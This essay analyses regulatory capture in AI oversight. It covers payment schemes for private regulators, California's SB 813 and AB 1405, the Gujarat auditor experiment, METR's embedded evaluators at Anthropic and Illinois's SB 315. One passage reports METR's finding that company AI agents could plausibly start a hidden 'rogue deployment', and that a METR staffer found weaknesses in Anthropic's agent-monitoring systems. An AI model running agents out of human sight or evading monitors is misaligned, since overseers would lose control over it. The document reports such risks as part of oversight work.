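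*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful work costs a regulator $1 million more per company than careless work. If the government pays a flat $3 million per company, a careless regulator keeps all of it and a careful one keeps $2 million. Paying a $3 million bounty for each violation caught instead can also discourage careful work. In the model, companies can see how hard their regulator works, and many behave safely only if it works hard. A careful regulator would then catch nothing and lose $1 million, so regulators would stop being careful and companies would go back to behaving unsafely.

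Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught. In the example, the careful regulator again keeps $2 million. The careless one keeps its $3 million only if the government fails to notice what it missed. If q is the chance that the government does notice, careful work pays better when

$3 million × (1 − q) < $2 million, so q > 1/3.

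This is a model, not evidence from a real market, but it suggests that a government that hands the job to private regulators still needs its own experts to catch the regulators' mistakes.

Ball would make private oversight voluntary. The government would authorise several private bodies, each of which would set a standard of care. A frontier developer that met one of these standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models, though civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. He thinks competing bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. How much the public gains depends entirely on the standard of care. If it is weak, the developer gives up very little, and people harmed by a misused model may lose their best chance of compensation.

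### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California considered something close to Ball's plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that March, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The committee's staff warned that such immunity gives people less reason to be careful.

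Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations probably had the expertise to become certifiers and that it was one of them, so it was promoting a law that would create demand for its own services. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have modified a certifier's plan. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed the bill.

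Governor Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations" and must set the criteria by January 2028. A company may pay its verifier market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no safe harbour, since an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

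Removing the safe harbour protected victims but also removed the main reason to hire a verifier. A company can still hire one to impress customers or a court, but it can also skip the expense if it expects a bad result.

The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a public standards commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Two of its seven seats were for AI businesses, and academia, civil society and workers had one each. The signed law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency has to consult labour and consumer groups only "as appropriate". Technology trade associations had opposed the July version, but legislators may have wanted to avoid the cost of a new body.

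Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors registered with the agency may sell audits of the systems and controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is much weaker than a licence because the law doesn't require the agency to test auditors' competence first. The agency publishes what auditors tell it about their methods and can remove those that break the rules.

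Under AB 1405, auditors can't assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, though reasonable payment from the audited company doesn't count. They must give their report to the company, but nobody has to publish it. Licensed accounting firms are treated as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. That may be sensible, since accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest, but it also gives the big accounting firms an easier way into a new market. It would be useful to know who asked for this provision.

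The two laws currently have little to apply to. The Assembly committee noted in July that California had not yet required independent audits of AI systems, although Illinois has.

### What paid auditors did in Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors who depend on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study conducted with the state's environmental regulator. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

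The researchers left about half of 473 plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. This fall came from changing how auditors worked, not from stricter limits.

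A plant in the old system didn't need to bribe anyone, because an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client. California's rule that payment can't depend on the result doesn't solve this problem, because a company could pay a verifier in full for a damning report and then not hire it again.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI audits. The researchers changed several things together, so it is unclear whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. An engineer can also check a pollution reading with a second probe in the chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. And with so few frontier developers and evaluators, an evaluator assigned at random would soon meet the same company again. But AI audits should be easier to corrupt than pollution readings because their results are harder to check, so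 these differences give little reason to trust audits that companies buy for themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He named METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR takes no money from AI companies, so at least in METR's case, the proposal avoids the problem of companies paying their own evaluators.

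Anthropic has since given six METR researchers roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, including company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that has less access and does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

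Within days, David Sacks attacked the plan in a post quoted by Townhall, calling it another bid for regulatory capture and saying METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Townhall column also makes many claims about Anthropic's donors, but these need to be checked against other sources because its author says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.

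Some of the ties are easy to confirm. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have come from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). On its website, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending donations to it. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor behind that fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

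METR also lists many supporters with no obvious stake in Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. The ban seems fairly new. In an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

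METR's access to AI companies' models used to be much narrower. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had been informal pilots. By mid-2026 it had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and seen some private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

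METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about overall risk. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

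This is good evidence that METR doesn't approve whatever Anthropic does. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's suspicion that the company and its evaluators are exaggerating the danger together, because METR would still criticise Anthropic for being too relaxed if he were right. A better test would be whether METR would report that a risk is smaller than Anthropic claims, and whether it holds Anthropic and its competitors to the same standard. The ties Sacks cites look more like a source of cultural capture than a financial interest, so adding evaluators with different backgrounds would help more than another rule about donations.

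Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks, and he found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. Some of the people he interviewed described inspectors being captured. Those inspectors had legal authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and could lose its access after a report the company disliked.

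Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If they are, embedded evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

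### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. None of the AI arrangements in the table meets both conditions.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody systematically |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers |
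| California's SB 813 | The company | The company may pay | Nobody has to |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody has to |

Anthropic's draft for a federal law, which the Assembly committee quotes, would also let developers choose their evaluators. It would give the evaluators an unredacted copy of the developer's risk report and bar them from having a financial interest in the developer.

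A legislature could instead charge frontier developers a levy and have an agency assign the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a company with revenue of $20 billion. Because the levy grows with revenue, it would be a poor tool for keeping out smaller competitors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which suggests that a few large developers could support several such organisations. The agency could then favour lenient or hostile evaluators, so it might need to choose by lot from a list of qualified candidates.

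The case for technical staff in government rests mostly on theory. In Nolan McCarty's model, officials lean towards companies because only the companies understand the subject, so officials who understood it themselves should lean less. In Bova and colleagues' model, the government must also be able to catch a careless regulator. But such staff are hard to hire. Barnes wrote that METR struggled to recruit because of the pay AI companies offered, and most agencies can offer less than METR.

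The evidence on cooling-off periods, which make people wait before joining a company they have overseen, is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal financial regulator, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. The prospect of a future job is more worrying when people can improve their chances by being lenient rather than strict. An AI auditor who hopes to work for the company she audits seems to be in that position, like the patent examiners.

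Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but the signed law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It also bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the company during the previous 12 months. A longer ban would make qualified auditors harder to find, because former employees of AI companies are some of the few people qualified to audit them. A state that wanted auditors to be both independent and qualified could pay them during the waiting period.

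Conflicts of interest are easy to disclose, but disclosure can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An auditor's statement that the company pays her may therefore protect the public less than it seems to.

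Disclosing contacts and drafts is more useful. Because Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was public, people can trace the company's influence on the bill. If JTC 21 published its members' proposals, people could also see who had shaped the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on funding changes that affect their independence, but it doesn't require them to log their contacts with companies.

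Of the safeguards, paying for public representation has the least evidence behind it. The EU already funds ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation to take part in standards work. Both can comment on drafts but have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory's count suggests that this hasn't balanced the committee, though one well-prepared expert can sometimes achieve more than ten who only watch. California lets consumer groups recover their costs when they make a substantial contribution to a decision on insurance rates. Under a similar rule, a union could recover the cost of examining a draft standard for hiring software, but only if its work proved useful.

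## How can a reader test a particular bill?

Proving capture usually takes letters, drafts and minutes that are still unpublished when a bill comes up for a vote. But the bill's text and most of the positions companies have taken on it are public, and readers can use the eight tests below to check them for warning signs. For frontier safety, readers can use the same benchmark applied earlier to the Californian and New York laws: testing before release, outside checks and early warning to the government.

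### Eight tests

| Test | Warning sign | Reassuring sign | Kind of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and who is exempt? | Newcomers face duties that existing firms escape, or the exemptions cover firms that could cause the harm | The duties follow the danger, and existing firms get no special treatment | Both |
| What does the bill demand beyond existing practice? | Leading firms already do everything in it | Leading firms would have to change what they do | Corrosive |
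| What does it cost relative to revenue? | The cost takes a much larger share of a small competitor's revenue | Small firms are exempt, or the cost grows with revenue | Entry-barrier |
| Who sets the standards? | The regulated firms set them, alone or in private | A public body with its own experts sets them and publishes the drafts | Both |
| Who pays the checker? | The firm chooses and pays its checker, or there is no checker | Someone else chooses and pays, or repeats the checks | Corrosive |
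| What legal protection do firms receive? | A safe harbour or preemption, with little asked in return | None, or only in return for duties at least as strict | Corrosive |
| Could the penalties change behaviour? | Breaking the rule costs less than obeying it | Breaking the rule costs more | Corrosive |
| Do private requests match public statements? | A firm praises the bill while it, or its trade association, asks for a weaker one or for a clause that hurts rivals | Its letters and its press releases ask for the same thing | Both |

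Readers need to apply all eight tests, because the features that help a bill pass some of them can make it fail others. A bill that binds nobody creates no barrier to entry, but it doesn't protect anyone either. A strict licence with severe penalties would do well on most of the corrosive tests but might still shut out every newcomer.

One warning sign proves little, because uncaptured bills often have one too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a certain sign appears in 60 percent of captured bills and 40 percent of the rest. An observer who initially puts the chance of capture at 30 percent should raise her estimate to 39 percent after finding the sign. If she then runs the other seven tests, each equally informative, and finds two more warning signs and five reassuring ones, her estimate should fall to about 16 percent, below the original 30 percent.

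That calculation assumes the signs are independent, and they often aren't. A sponsor who fears a veto may cut both the fines and the audits for that reason, so the observer should treat the two cuts as one piece of evidence. Some signs also matter much more than others, so she shouldn't just count them. A clause that permanently exempted OpenAI would outweigh seven reassuring results.

### Illinois's SB 315: coverage, demands and cost

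Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He said Congress had passed nothing similar because many of its members were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law should also be checked for industry influence.

The bill moved quickly. State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the text on 11 May as an amendment to an older bill. Ten days later the Senate adopted that amendment and three others, and passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it unchanged, 110 to 0, on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Legislators had seen a similar bill, SB 3261, in February, so the ideas were not entirely new to them.

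The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. A developer with less revenue that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Existing companies get no special exemption. The Act therefore seems unlikely to keep new competitors out, and that should hold for a while even as training gets cheaper. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but the revenue threshold will spare small developers the heavier duties.

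Someone worried mainly about catastrophe will like the revenue threshold less, because it exempts a well-funded laboratory with no customers from the audit. Like California's law, an earlier version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation.

SB 315 is also narrower than a bill by its House sponsor, Daniel Didech. His *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have covered large chatbot providers too and required plans for protecting children. Leaving child protection out of SB 315 may not have been a concession to industry. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Senate treated SB 315 as part of a package of eight bills, so it could deal with chatbots separately.

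Most of SB 315's requirements resemble those in California and New York law. On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, so complying with those parts can't have been very hard. The bill also requires an annual audit, which no American state had previously required of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit is a reassuring sign that the bill requires more than existing practice.

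The audit mostly tests whether a developer kept its own promises, though the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told WTOP News that the next step would be more outside evaluation of the risks themselves.

Few estimates exist of what frontier laws cost companies, and none seems to have been published for SB 315. The audit is probably the largest new expense. If it takes ten people a year at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $5 million, which seems a high estimate for checking whether a company followed its own document. That is 1 percent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and far less for the biggest ones. The audit would have to cost $25 million a year to take 5 percent of the smaller developer's revenue, and start-ups pay nothing for it. The audit's cost is therefore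 at most weak evidence of entry-barrier capture.

Large developers must also pay the state's costs of running the law, each contributing a "pro rata share". The Act doesn't specify whether the state should divide these costs equally or by revenue. If ten developers shared $2 million equally, each would pay $200,000, a negligible amount for a large developer.

### SB 315: standards, auditors and penalties

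Developers define their own danger thresholds under SB 315, as they do in California and New York. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for AI safety, and the Act doesn't require any public body to write them. If nobody else does, the developers and the auditors they hire will probably decide what counts as best practice, which is a warning sign of corrosive capture.

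TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made a related complaint, telling a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on similar grounds. The centre replies that audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to develop methods. The lack of standards is also as good a reason for the state to write some as it is to drop the audit.

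The centre sees a bigger problem in the frameworks themselves, because some contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find that a company broke such a promise, so a vague framework protects the company from an unfavourable audit. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum standards for frameworks, as Gounardes has proposed in New York.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The Act forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. A small firm might earn most of its income from one developer, since there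 are perhaps only five to ten to serve. A developer could presumably also choose a nonprofit such as METR, since the Act allows payment but doesn't require it.

SB 315 does have one useful protection. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, including the auditor's method and any conflicts of interest. Outsiders could then see if a company changed auditors after a damning report. Checking the auditor's work would be much harder, because the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Even the attorney general seems entitled only to a redacted report. The bill also doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks the way engineers did in Gujarat.

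SB 315 does well on legal protection. It leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place, although victims can't sue under the Act itself. A developer may follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. The Act also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, which is a small loss when the state has its own rules.

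A rival bill, SB 3444, fails this test. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reports that these harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, including when caused by a nuclear or biological weapon that the AI had helped someone create.

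The penalties are the weakest part of SB 315. Only the attorney general can seek them, and they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer that skipped five annual audits would save $25 million and pay at most $13 million in fines for skipping them. The fines would exceed the savings only if an audit cost less than $2.6 million. A court might also find other violations, and a company caught without an audit would be embarrassed and might do worse in a lawsuit. For the largest developers, those risks probably matter more than a $3 million fine, which is 0.015 percent of $20 billion.

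### SB 315: what companies asked for

OpenAI was backing SB 3444 in April 2026, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill's text supports his description. It would have let a developer comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency, and OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept much the same two substitutes in August 2025.

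Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the bill's safe harbour and had merely been silent about it. That claim is hard to accept, because the bill mainly limited liability. The episode is a warning sign about OpenAI, though a different bill passed.

OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement. One reason it gave in its newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, was that the bill would advance an emerging national framework, which is consistent with wanting a single set of rules. But the company also accepted a new burden without getting any protection in return, which is some evidence against corrosive capture, even if public criticism prompted the endorsement.

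Anthropic supported SB 315 and got changes to it. Capitol News Illinois reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency management agency by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. But as enacted, the disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An investigator should find out who wanted the limits on note-taking and who wanted the delay, which gives Congress more time to override the audit requirement before the first audit.

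Google, Meta and xAI are harder to judge because they did not immediately reply when NBC News asked about the bill for a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted. Their silence doesn't rule out opposition, since a company can stay silent while its trade association opposes the bill.

The case for entry-barrier capture is weak, since the Illinois law spares small developers and several industry groups opposed it. The signs of corrosive capture are stronger, but the audit requirement survived that opposition and brought the law closer to the benchmark than California's or New York's. Illinois also copied some weaknesses from New York's rewritten law. The maximum fines are the same, and both laws require developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If industry pressure produced those terms in New York, companies didn't need to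 ask for them again in Illinois.

Uniform state laws save companies money, but states that copy a law also copy any clause that somebody weakened. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A reader testing a bill based on another state's law should therefore test the original too.

### Five other proposals

In the next table, "Entry" and "Corrosive" mark warning signs of the two kinds of capture, and "None" means no clear warning sign. A question mark shows where reasonable readers might choose a different score. The last column covers the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

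| Test | Licensing, 2023 | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 | SB 813, as signed | Preemption without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Entry? | Entry? | None? | Corrosive? | Corrosive |
| New demands | None | None | Corrosive | Corrosive? | Corrosive |
| Cost relative to revenue | Unclear | Entry? | None | None | None |
| Standards | None | None? | Corrosive | None? | Corrosive |
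| Who pays the checker | Unclear | Corrosive | Corrosive | Corrosive | Corrosive |
| Legal protection | Unclear | None | None | None | Corrosive |
| Penalties | None | None | Corrosive? | Corrosive | Corrosive |
| Requests and statements | Corrosive? | Corrosive? | Unclear | Unclear | None? |

People often disagree about whom a bill should bind because they judge it by different standards. Altman's proposed licence would have applied to small companies once their models could compete with OpenAI's. Someone worried about market concentration would see that as a barrier to competition, while someone worried about catastrophe would see it as a sensible precaution. They would disagree in the same way about the EU's rules, which apply above a compute threshold regardless of the developer's revenue. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, which the first person would favour and the second would oppose.

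How SB 813 rates depends on what it is compared with. It doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, so it looks weak beside a compulsory audit, but it may be better than having no official verifiers. The scores for standards are debatable for both SB 813 and the European rules, because a state agency or independent experts write the standards, but AI companies get better access to those writers than most other groups do.

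SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million may be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing is inexpensive, but it is unlikely to stop a company from hiding a test result that would delay a valuable product.

OpenAI's requests can also be read in two ways. In 2022 it asked EU officials for lighter rules, and in May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to require licences. He could have sincerely believed that existing models were fairly safe and future ones would not be. On preemption, companies have mostly asked in public for what they wanted, so there is little mismatch between their public and private positions. A reader might still object that OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules is hard to reconcile with a moratorium that contained none.

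The moratorium has six warning signs, but nearly all of them arise because it overrides state laws and requires nothing of developers in return, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent signs would be. A reader who thinks state AI laws do more harm than good would also start from a different benchmark and might fill in the whole column differently. The licensing proposal has far fewer warning signs, but its one sign of entry-barrier capture could matter more than all the others, because a company that is refused a licence can't compete.
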